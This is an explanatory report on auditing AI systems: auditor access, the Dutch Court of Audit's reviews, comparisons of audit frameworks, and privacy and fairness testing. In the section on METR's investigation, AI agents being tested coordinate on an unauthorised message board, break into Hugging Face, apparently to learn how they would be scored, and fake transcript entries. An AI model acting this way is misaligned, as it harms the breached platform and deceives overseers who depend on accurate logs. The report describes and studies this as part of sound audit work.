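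The Court could not get even the documents for that software. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the algorithm to a supplier under a contract that had no clear terms about it. The office did not know which variables the software used, so the Court could not find out either. An auditor who depends on the auditee's records will have the same problem whenever the auditee has bought a system without obtaining the right to inspect it.

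The state secretary for digitalisation took the results seriously and asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. The officers said the algorithms could. Several organisations did not fully accept the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

The police eventually retired their crime-prediction system, from December 2025. The government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, attributes the decision to one of the police's regular evaluations, so it is unclear whether the audit contributed. The Court of Audit has continued to examine government algorithms. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in total. They said they had not weighed the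 opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. The Court's report on the justice ministry's 2025 accounts has a chapter on another police algorithm, iTrechter.

### METR's access to OpenAI's logs and staff

Outside investigators can also work mainly from logs. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents had coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days investigating at its offices. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

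OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

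The investigators' first sample shows why auditors should ask how logs were selected. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Auditors can learn little from such a sample about agents that used the board but took no part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out the sample's limitations, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent whose transcript mentioned the board during the period.

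They then checked the transcripts against the board by drawing 100 messages from it at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The logs were still not entirely accurate. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such faked entries. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

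Many transcripts also ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught their AI assistants making several mistakes and admit that they might not have noticed deliberate deception.

Even so, the investigators could work out from what the agents did and wrote that about 1,200 of them had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI's test would score them. They could say much less about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved like this. One researcher mentioned in an interview that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be part of the explanation, but checking this was out of scope and the investigators had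 no records to check it against.

METR has proposed broader investigations to look for such root causes. It accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The published report marks where OpenAI removed something important, including details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

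### Whether staff can speak to auditors

The METR investigators praised the researchers they met as forthcoming. Less than two months after they published, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to outside evaluators. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

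OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

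These accounts do not settle whether the researchers broke a legitimate confidentiality rule or whether OpenAI punished them for doing their work. Such uncertainty makes auditing harder, because employees who do not know which conversations are permitted have a reason to say less, and the auditor may be unable to tell when they are holding back. A written audit agreement can reduce the problem by specifying which staff may speak, what they may disclose, and whether a manager will be in the room.

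## What fourteen audit frameworks ask about

Many auditors take their questions from published frameworks. In a Delft thesis, Sewandono broke fourteen frameworks into 595 questions and labelled each by subject. The percentages in the thesis imply that about 16% of the questions concern quality (how good the data and the model's results are), 10% fairness, 6% privacy and 4% robustness (whether the system still works when inputs or conditions change). About a third concern how the organisation manages the system, which an auditor can often check from records and interviews alone.

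These figures are rough because they depend on how the frameworks' publishers worded their questions and how one student labelled the questions. For several frameworks, an equally reasonable choice of labels would change the result.

### Finding and labelling 595 questions

In early 2023, Sewandono searched Google Scholar and Scopus, two databases of academic literature, for combinations of words meaning AI, audit and framework. The search returned about 2,000 documents. Sewandono discarded anything published before 2018, anything not in English, and anything about using AI to carry out audits, which left 46 documents about auditing AI. Sewandono could obtain forty of them, and nine of those contained a framework. The literature also cited seven other frameworks, and five of those met the same criteria. The Google Scholar search covered only titles, so it could have missed a framework with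 an unusual title that nobody else had cited.

Six of the fourteen come from academic publications. They include Akula and Garibay's paper and capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for checking whether a system conforms to the EU's AI Act. Another six come from auditing bodies or regulators:

- the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework
- the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), by an expert group that the European Commission set up
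- NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology
- frameworks from three professional associations: ISACA, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and NOREA, which represents Dutch IT auditors

The last two come from industry. One is SMACTR, Google's procedure for internal audits, and the other is a set of recommendations that Sewandono credits to OpenAI.

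Sewandono first noted subjects as they came up in the questions, then refined the notes into 23 labels, including privacy, documentation, periodic assessment and environmental impact. The usual next step is to reduce the labels to five to seven broad themes, but Sewandono skipped it to avoid losing detail. The thesis does not describe a second person checking the labels.

A question could have as many labels as seemed to fit. For example, Akula and Garibay ask whether anyone has stress-tested the algorithm, and Sewandono labelled that question reliability, robustness, fairness, documentation and quality. That is defensible, because a stress test might show that the applicant-ranking model becomes both less accurate and less fair to women when applications are incomplete. Because a question can have several labels, the percentages for a single framework add up to more than 100. Akula and Garibay's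 18 questions have 48 labels in total.

### Nine frameworks compared

The table gives the share of each framework's questions that Sewandono labelled with each of the four themes, and the most common label.

| Framework | Questions | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness | Quality | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akula and Garibay | 18 | 17% | 22% | 28% | 33% | management, quality (33% each) |
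| capAI | 40 | 3% | 10% | 8% | 23% | management (45%) |
| ALTAI | 135 | 7% | 19% | 6% | 7% | stakeholders (36%) |
| Court of Audit | 79 | 11% | 5% | 1% | 15% | management (42%) |
| NOREA | 124 | 8% | 6% | 4% | 26% | management (28%) |
| NIST | 72 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 8% | documentation (47%) |
| ISACA | 14 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 43% | quality, system description (43% each) |
| IIA | 24 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 25% | management (46%) |
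| SMACTR | 23 | 4% | 17% | 4% | 13% | management (43%) |

Of the four themes, quality has the largest share in seven of the nine frameworks, and fairness does in the other two, ALTAI and SMACTR.

A topic can make up a large share of a framework and still have very few questions. Fairness makes up a slightly larger share of Akula and Garibay's framework than of ALTAI, but their framework has four fairness questions and ALTAI has 25. An auditor who used ALTAI on the applicant-ranking model would ask separately whether the developer's definition of fairness is in common use, whether the developer considered other definitions, whether it consulted the people affected, and how it measures the result. One of Akula and Garibay's four questions is simply whether the system is biased. Privacy makes up a smaller share of the Court of Audit's framework than of Akula and Garibay's, but the Court's has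 nine privacy questions and theirs has three.

NIST's 1% for fairness is a single item on whether the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. That item could cover everything in ALTAI's 25 questions on the subject, and NIST publishes a separate playbook with suggested actions for each item. Documentation is NIST's most common label because many items end with a requirement that the organisation document what it has done.

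The zeros are even less reliable. Sewandono labelled the IIA's question about preparing for new regulations, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), only as management, but labelled questions about GDPR compliance in ALTAI and ISACA's framework as privacy. Sewandono put the IIA's question about whether anyone has stress-tested the AI's vulnerabilities under security and control, but counted Akula and Garibay's stress-testing question towards robustness. With consistent labels, the IIA would have one question on privacy and one on robustness, or 4% each. The table shows no robustness questions for NIST, but NIST's framework has one item on whether the system is valid and reliable and another on its security and resilience.

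For eight of the fourteen frameworks, the number of questions in Sewandono's appendix also differs from the total used to calculate the percentages. Most of the gaps are small. ALTAI has 131 questions in the appendix and 135 in the total, and the Court of Audit has 82 in the appendix and 79 in the total. But an academic framework on environmental, social and governance impacts has 39 questions in the appendix and only 22 in the total, so its percentages could be well off. The appendix contains 604 questions in all.

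### Averages by type of publisher

Sewandono also averaged the percentages for each type of publisher.

| Publisher | Frameworks | Average number of questions | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 6 | 19 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 17% |
| Auditing or regulatory | 6 | 75 | 6% | 8% | 3% | 21% |
| Industry | 2 | 16 | 8% | 14% | 2% | 12% |

Sewandono attributes most of these differences to the publishers' outlooks. On this view, technology companies emphasise fairness and privacy because they need public trust. But Sewandono warns that the small number of industry frameworks skews the data. The problem is severe, because the average of 8% for privacy comes from only two questions, one in each framework. The recommendations credited to OpenAI have only nine questions, so each one accounts for 11% of the total.

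The academic averages depend heavily on Akula and Garibay. Without their 18 questions, the average for robustness would fall from 9% to about 6%, and for privacy from 4% to about 2%. This one short paper therefore accounts for much of the apparent threefold difference between academics' and regulators' interest in robustness.

These averages also give every framework equal weight, so ISACA's 14 questions count as much as ALTAI's 135. Pooling all 448 questions from auditing bodies and regulators would lower quality's share from 21% to about 16%.

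The difference in length is larger and doesn't depend on labels, though ISACA's framework is shorter than the average academic one. The auditors Sewandono interviewed wanted standard procedures to make their reports comparable, which favours long frameworks that cover many kinds of system.

### Akula and Garibay's 18 questions

Akula and Garibay's framework is short enough to check every label. Ten of the 18 questions have at least one of the four themes.

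| No. | Subject of the question | Privacy | Fairness | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Response to made-up inputs | – | – | yes | – |
| 3 | Overall performance | – | – | yes | yes |
| 4 | Performance over a range of inputs and outputs | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Consistency under small changes | – | – | yes | – |
| 7 | Stress testing | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | Trade-offs between bias, privacy and performance | yes | yes | – | yes |
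| 10 | Governance of the data's quality and integrity | yes | – | – | yes |
| 11 | Relevance of the data to the intended use | – | – | – | yes |
| 13 | Respect for privacy in handling data | yes | – | – | – |
| 14 | Bias in the system | – | yes | – | – |
| | Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Eight of the framework's 18 questions have none of the four themes. They cover legal compliance, the size of the network, risk mitigation, access to data, transparent procedures, public disclosure, explanations of the system's outputs, and backups. Of the other ten, five have one theme, two have two, and three have three. The theme totals also add up to 18, but only because questions with more than one theme are counted more than once.

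If Sewandono had assigned each of the ten questions only one theme, privacy could have had between one and three questions, and quality between one and six.

The number 18 also depends partly on Sewandono, who turned Akula and Garibay's prose into questions. Questions 10 to 13 appear to come from one sentence, which requires data governance to cover the data's quality and integrity, its relevance, access procedures and respect for privacy. Questions 6 to 8 probably come from a sentence in the description of Level 6 access that mentions network size, stress testing and trade-offs. So two sentences may account for seven of the 18 questions, and a different reader could have turned them into two questions or ten.

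Sewandono also left some things out. Akula and Garibay mention three attacks that an auditor could try:

- participation inference, which tests for a particular person's data in the training set
- inversion, which tries to reconstruct data from what the model reveals
- copying, which tries to build a near-equivalent of the model

None of these three attacks became a question. If all three had, and all were classed as privacy questions, privacy's share of the list would have risen from 3 of 18 (17%) to 6 of 21 (29%). The omission also changes the kind of audit the list describes, because an auditor could answer the three existing privacy questions largely from records but would need access to the model to run the attacks.

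Sewandono's labels record the subject of a question but not the depth of access needed to answer it. ALTAI asks whether a definition of fairness is in common use, and Akula and Garibay ask whether the system is biased. Each question counts once towards fairness. For the applicant-ranking model, the developer's design document could answer the first question but not the second. A framework could therefore devote a fifth of its questions to fairness without requiring anyone to measure how fair the system is.

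### Eighty entries under robustness and safety

The seven headings of Sewandono's merged framework come from the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI.

| Heading | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 33 | 13% |
| Technical robustness and safety | 80 | 33% |
| Privacy and data governance | 22 | 9% |
| Transparency | 21 | 9% |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 33 | 13% |
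| Societal and environmental well-being | 13 | 5% |
| Accountability | 43 | 18% |

Robustness was the rarest of the four themes in the original questions, at about 4%. In the merged framework, a third of the entries come under a heading with "robustness" in its name, mostly because the heading is much broader than the original theme. The principles have no separate heading for quality, so most questions about accuracy and training data went under this one.

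Other entries have little to do with either robustness or quality. About ten of the 80 concern user accounts, access rights and passwords, including whether the organisation changes people's access when they leave. Several concern bias, and one covers whether the organisation has carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people whose personal data it uses. Only eleven entries deal with reliability and robustness in the narrow sense, such as testing whether the model gives consistent results when its inputs vary.

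The entries on passwords and access rights come largely from the Court of Audit and reflect AI auditing's roots in IT auditing. Sewandono compared the fourteen frameworks with four well-known IT audit standards and frameworks, and found that the IT ones concentrate on risk, security, performance and business value, and omit fairness, explainability, safety and environmental impact. The merged list therefore contains mature questions about computer security and newer, often vaguer ones about the effects of AI.

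Sewandono suggests that the robustness heading is so large because technical questions tend to be more specific and because many of the original frameworks take a technical or IT-audit perspective. The list of sources for each entry supports the first explanation. One entry, on whether anyone has assessed the system's impact on society as a whole, replaces 18 questions from four frameworks. The entry about changing departing employees' access comes from one question. Both count as one entry, although the first could take a team months to answer and the second an afternoon.

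Some of the 245 entries are repeated. The auditors Sewandono interviewed wanted a question to appear under every relevant heading, so Sewandono removed duplicates only within a heading. The data protection impact assessment appears under robustness and safety, privacy, and accountability. Two entries, on whether the model is publicly accessible and on gaps between the system's intended and actual uses, each appear word for word under two headings. Sewandono did not expect auditors to use the whole list and paired it with a procedure for choosing the headings that matter most.

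### Counting documents instead of questions

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) counted audit subjects differently in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They reviewed "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other and with their surroundings. For the applicant-ranking model, such an audit might check whether the software that reads CVs passes the right details to the model, or how recruiters use the ranking. If a language model summarised the applications first, the audit could also check whether its summaries distorted the scores.

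In November 2024 Davis and colleagues searched six databases and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Of these, 58 met their criteria. Davis and colleagues did more than Sewandono to keep the results from depending on one person's judgement. Two reviewers voted on whether each document should be read in full, and all three reviewers independently coded a third of the final set before the lead reviewer coded the whole set.

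They recorded which parts of a system each document dealt with, an aspect of scope that Sewandono's labels mostly leave out. Data and other inputs came up in 87.9% of the documents, the model in 67.2%, and the user's interaction with the system in only 48.3%. They also found that the audits assessed 33 different qualities in total, and that each document covered seven on average.

Davis and colleagues' percentages are shares of documents, so a document with one privacy test counts as much as a document with twenty. The fairest comparison with Sewandono therefore uses the number of frameworks with at least one question on a theme.

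| Theme | Share of Sewandono's 595 questions | Frameworks with at least one question | Share of Davis and colleagues' 58 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | about 16% | 13 of 14 (93%) | 69.0% ("technical performance") |
| Fairness | about 10% | 12 of 14 (86%) | 31.0% |
| Privacy | about 6% | 10 of 14 (71%) | 19.0% |
| Robustness | about 4% | 9 of 14 (64%) | 48.3% |

Quality comes first on all three measures, though "technical performance" is narrower than Sewandono's "quality", which includes data quality. The 31.0% figure understates the attention to fairness, because Davis and colleagues counted "lack of bias" (44.8%) and "non-discrimination" (25.9%) separately. The percentages can't be added because a document can appear in all three categories, but at least 44.8% of the documents covered fairness in some form.

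Robustness moves from last place to second or nearly second. The change of unit does not explain this, since robustness is still last when the unit is the framework. The choice of documents probably matters more. Four-fifths of Davis and colleagues' documents are journal or conference papers, and the academic frameworks in Sewandono's sample had the highest average for robustness. More than a third of Davis and colleagues' documents concern healthcare, where failures are dangerous. There is also reason for a general checklist to include at least one question about privacy, while a paper about a particular medical system may leave privacy out.

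Neither collection represents AI auditing as a whole. Davis and colleagues excluded ISO standards and relied on academic databases, which they acknowledge may under-represent work by industry and community groups. About two-thirds of their documents propose or conceptualise an audit approach rather than apply an existing one. At least one of Sewandono's fourteen frameworks is also among Davis and colleagues' 58 documents.

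Counting questions can miss much of what the documents in their review produced. Only 17.2% produced a set of questions, while 53.4% produced numerical measurements. An auditor who runs one test on a million applications may learn more about a model than one who asks a hundred questions, but would score lower on a count of questions.

A label such as "technical performance" can also leave unclear what the auditor measured. Davis and colleagues found that many documents treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. For example, an audit of melanoma classification systems measured only the models. Few documents covered qualities specific to integration. Compatibility between parts came up in 10.3%, completeness in 8.6% and oversight in 6.9%.

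Davis and colleagues found that access often shaped how the audits were designed. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, with limits on access to material such as datasets and model parameters, and only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors directly. A subject may therefore be rare in published audits because auditors could not get the material to study it, even if they thought it important.

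### Frameworks that have changed since 2023

Sewandono's search predates the publication of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and at least two of the fourteen frameworks have since changed or are about to change.

The IIA's percentages in the comparison above, including its zeros for privacy and robustness, describe the framework it replaced in September 2024. Sewandono dates that framework to 2018, but the IIA's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* dates it to 2017 and describes it as still largely relevant six years later. The new version covers the governance, management and auditing of AI, and the IIA (2024) describes it as practical guidance. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* announced tools for applying it in August 2026.

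NIST is revising its framework too. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect several of the 72 items, including those on having a diverse team make decisions about risk, on the demographic diversity of the people who define the system's context, and possibly on the environmental impact of training models. The instruction does not mention bias or fairness, so NIST may keep its only item on fairness.

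## Privacy questions and the access they need

Only about 6% of the questions in Sewandono's fourteen frameworks concern privacy, and the word covers two subjects. One is whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully, which an auditor can largely establish from records. The other is whether the model reveals its training data. The auditor has to test the model to find this out, and usually needs a sample of the training data as well.

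| Question about the applicant-ranking model | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the developer have a legal ground for using each application? | Contracts, privacy notices and an impact assessment |
| Does it delete applications on time? | The deletion policy and a look at the database |
| Can an outsider work out whose applications trained the model? | The model's scores, plus applications that did and did not train it |
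| Does the training method limit such leaks as much as the developer claims? | The ability to add records and retrain the model, or to observe training |

Frameworks do not always separate data protection from attacks that extract information from a model. Akula and Garibay put both under a single heading. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of data protection checklists, reproduces 86 cards from the PLOT4ai project. The card on membership inference, the standard test for leaks of training data, is labelled "Security", although the collection's summary lists inference attacks under privacy. An auditor who selected cards by label could complete a privacy audit without asking whether the model leaks training data.

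### Lawful handling of personal data

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) contains detailed questions written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The auditor first records whether the organisation has a data protection impact assessment, permission to reuse data and data-sharing agreements. Later questions cover the legal grounds for using personal data at each stage, whether the organisation has removed or masked data it does not need, and when it will erase the rest.

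For the applicant-ranking model, the auditor would want to know whether rejected applicants knew their applications would be used to train a model. The auditor can answer most questions of this kind from documents, but may also have to search the developer's database for applications that should already have been deleted. Neither task requires running the model.

Records are less useful for checking claims about the model itself. One question on the checklist is whether anyone has analysed the risk of re-identifying people in anonymised data. If the analysis concludes that nobody could recover an applicant's details from the model, only a test can show whether that is right.

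### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a developer trained a model only on job applications to one retail chain, an employer who learned that an employee's application was in the training data would know that the employee had applied there.

The simplest attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have already seen. The attacker gives the model a record, compares the output with the correct answer, and guesses "member" if the error is below some threshold. Two rates measure how well this works: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members.

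An auditor can calculate these rates only with records known to be in or out of the training data, so the test usually needs a sample of that data. The non-members also have to resemble the members. If the members applied in 2023 and the non-members in 2025, the attack may be detecting the year of application instead of membership.

### Differential privacy and the audit bound

Some developers claim a mathematical limit on such leaks, called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

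P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, such as 1 in 100,000. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. If δ is negligible, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) doubt that a guarantee as weak as ε = 8 means much in the worst case, but note that accurate models often need values that high.

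The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. A proof then gives an upper limit on ε, but this limit holds only if the software does what the proof assumes. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists wrongly calibrated noise and faulty sampling of records among the errors that can break the guarantee.

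An audit approaches ε from below. The auditor attacks the training method and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. The calculation follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the trained models that would lead the attacker to guess "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of getting such a model is the TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. Therefore

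TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack has a TPR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.01, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(0.20 / 0.01) = ln 20, or about 3.0. A developer's claim that ε = 2 would therefore be false, because it would limit the TPR to about 0.074 at that FPR. The result would be consistent with a claim that ε = 8 but would not confirm it, because a better attack might show that ε is higher than 8.

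### Why sampling error weakens the bound

The auditor knows only how often the attack succeeded in a limited number of trials, not the true rates. To be confident in the bound, the auditor has to allow for luck by using the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. The FPR matters most because it is small and in the denominator. With 1,000 trials on each side and 95% confidence, the bound in the example falls from 3.0 to about 2.3. With 100 trials on each side, the FPR estimate rests on a single false positive, and the bound falls to about 0.8, which is too low to refute the claim of ε = 2.

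In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited a real model with a claimed ε of 4. Their attack had a true-positive rate of 0.017 and a false-positive rate of 0.002, which would give a lower bound on ε of about 2.1 if the rates were exact. Because they estimated the rates from 1,000 trials, they could establish only that ε was at least 0.31. With that many trials, even an attack that never failed could not have established a lower bound above 5.60.

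Running more trials takes a lot of compute because the guarantee covers the training method, not one finished model, so each trial means training a model again with fresh noise. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) avoided this in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. They prepared 5,000 test records, known as canaries, and randomly included each one with 50% probability in a single training run. The auditor then guessed which canaries had been included. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, so a much higher success rate over many guesses is evidence of a larger ε.

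Auditors can also inflate the bound by accident. Dorseuil and colleagues found that several well-known audits had tried many thresholds and reported whichever gave the highest bound, without correcting for the choice. In simulations where the true value was known, up to 19.4% of bounds calculated this way were too high, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5%. A regulator who treats a bound above the claimed ε as a violation could accuse a compliant developer in almost one in five audits. One remedy is to use one part of the results to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound.

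### Black-box and white-box privacy audits compared

In this research, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the attacker the auditor imitates, not the auditor's own access. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), a white-box attacker sees the intermediate versions of the model during training, while a black-box attacker can only insert records beforehand and see how the final model responds to them. These terms do not match Casper and colleagues' access levels. Their black-box access does not let an auditor insert training records, and an auditor who received the finished weights would not see the intermediate versions. Even a black-box audit of this kind therefore requires the developer to share its training software or run it for the auditor.

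Nasr and colleagues tested DP-SGD in 2021 against six attackers of increasing strength. The weakest could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. It did little better than chance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and produced the bound of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The strongest could choose the entire dataset and alter the gradients during training, and its results matched the proven limit. Most of the advantage came from interfering with training, and seeing every intermediate model was hardly more useful than seeing the final one.

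Later work still showed a gap between white-box and black-box audits. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, needed only two training runs to get white-box bounds close to the claimed ε on ordinary datasets. Their black-box bound on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.6 at a claimed ε of 8, according to Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*.

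Annamalai and De Cristofaro narrowed the gap by choosing the model's starting weights. They first trained the model on similar data, so that ordinary records barely changed it during the private training and the inserted record stood out. The proof for DP-SGD allows any starting weights, so this is a fair test of the guarantee. At a claimed ε of 10, they reported these black-box bounds:

| What they trained | Ordinary starting weights | Chosen starting weights |
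|---|---|---|
| Whole model, MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| Whole model, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| Last layer only, CIFAR-10 | 7.69 | 8.30 |

Dorseuil and colleagues reran several of these audits in 2026 and recalculated the bounds with valid statistics. One was an audit by Cebere and colleagues (2025), in which the attacker sees only the starting and final models but can insert gradients during training.

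| Audit | Simulated attacker | Claimed ε | Bound by the original method | Best valid bound | Valid bound as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | White-box | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 | 46% |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | White-box | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 | 67% |
| Steinke and colleagues | White-box, one training run | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 39% |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Black-box, last layer only | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 | 69% |
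| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Black-box, last layer only | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | 81% |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model, inserted gradients | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 | 83% |

At a claimed ε of 4, the valid black-box bound is higher than the valid white-box one. The audits used different models and numbers of training runs, so this does not mean that black-box attackers are stronger. Part of the drop from the original bounds occurs because the valid methods are conservative, not because the old ones had errors. Still, the results show that an auditor can obtain a bound close to the claimed ε without seeing the intermediate models.

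Black-box audits come closest when the developer trains only the last layer of an existing model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also got higher bounds with smaller datasets and a lower cap on each record's influence. With only 1,000 training records, their bounds for whole models rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. A black-box audit of the applicant-ranking model might therefore be nearly as informative as a white-box one if the developer had adapted the last layer of an existing language model. If the developer had trained a large model from scratch on millions of applications, auditors could learn little about the true ε from a low black-box bound.

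The main advantage of white-box access may be that audits need fewer training runs. Few developers would retrain a model hundreds of times for an auditor if each run cost millions of dollars. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a white-box method that can detect a violation before a single training run has finished, whereas conventional black-box audits have to repeat the whole run for every observation. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) get tighter white-box bounds from one run by using the full strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess.

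Black-box audits may also miss leaks. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes training examples that stand out, as canaries usually do. Audits that inserted unusual examples and looked only at the final model then gave lower bounds on ε of about zero. The filter barely reduced accuracy and did not change the proven upper limit on ε. Modi and colleagues suggest that either the filtered method is more private than the proof can show or the audits are too weak to detect the leaks. An auditor who did not know about the filter might take a bound of zero as proof of strong privacy, so it helps to see the training code too.

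### How a privacy audit can expose personal data

To test a finished model for leaks, an auditor needs some of the applications that the developer is supposed to protect. The auditor also needs comparable applications that the developer did not use for training, so the audit involves people whose data the model could not have revealed. Storing copies on the auditor's computers creates one more place from which someone could steal them.

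Privacy and audit access can conflict before an audit begins, when the developer decides what data to keep. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers whether the developer has set deadlines for erasing personal data, whether it has a policy of keeping a sample of training data for audits, and whether that policy keeps the risk to the people concerned low. Keeping every application after training prolongs the risk of a leak, but if the developer erases them all, there is nothing left to test the model with later.

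A small sample limits the exposure but also weakens the test. In the earlier example, cutting the trials on each side from 1,000 to 100 reduced the bound from 2.3 to 0.8. That calculation assumes independent trials, but records tested on the same model are not independent, so a real sample of 100 members and 100 non-members could support a bound below 0.8.

Canaries avoid much of the problem because the auditor can invent thousands of applications from fictional people, which expose nobody. But the developer has to add them before training, and they may make the model slightly worse. In Steinke and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 76% with canaries and 78% without them. Nasr and colleagues found in 2021 that records designed to stand out leaked more than ordinary ones, so canaries are better for checking a guarantee meant to protect everyone, while real applications are better for estimating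 the risk to a typical applicant.

If the model is already in use and the developer will not retrain it, the auditor's test has to use real applications, but the auditor may not need to receive them. The developer can run the test itself, as in one version of Casper and colleagues' de facto white-box access, and return only the numbers of correct and incorrect guesses. The auditor then needs some way to check that the developer used the right applications and reported every result.

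## Fairness questions and the access they need

To test a model for fairness, an auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, and many organisations have never recorded that. Some fairness measures also require data on what happened after the decision, such as how well an applicant did in the job, so the access an auditor needs depends on the measure.

### Three measures of fairness

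Statistical parity, or demographic parity, holds if a model selects members of different groups at the same rate. For the applicant-ranking model, "selected" means that the score is high enough for a recruiter to read the application. In the formula, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that the applicant is a":

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

The impact ratio expresses how far a model is from statistical parity:

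impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The four-fifths rule compares this ratio with 0.8, and New York City's bias-audit law makes auditors of hiring tools calculate it.

Equality of opportunity compares only the applicants who would do well in the job:

P(selected | woman who would do well) = P(selected | man who would do well)

| Measure | What the auditor needs | Level on Koshiyama and colleagues' scale |
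|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The model's decisions and each person's group | 3 |
| Impact ratio | The model's decisions and each person's group | 3 |
| Equality of opportunity | The decisions, each person's group and the true outcomes | 4 |

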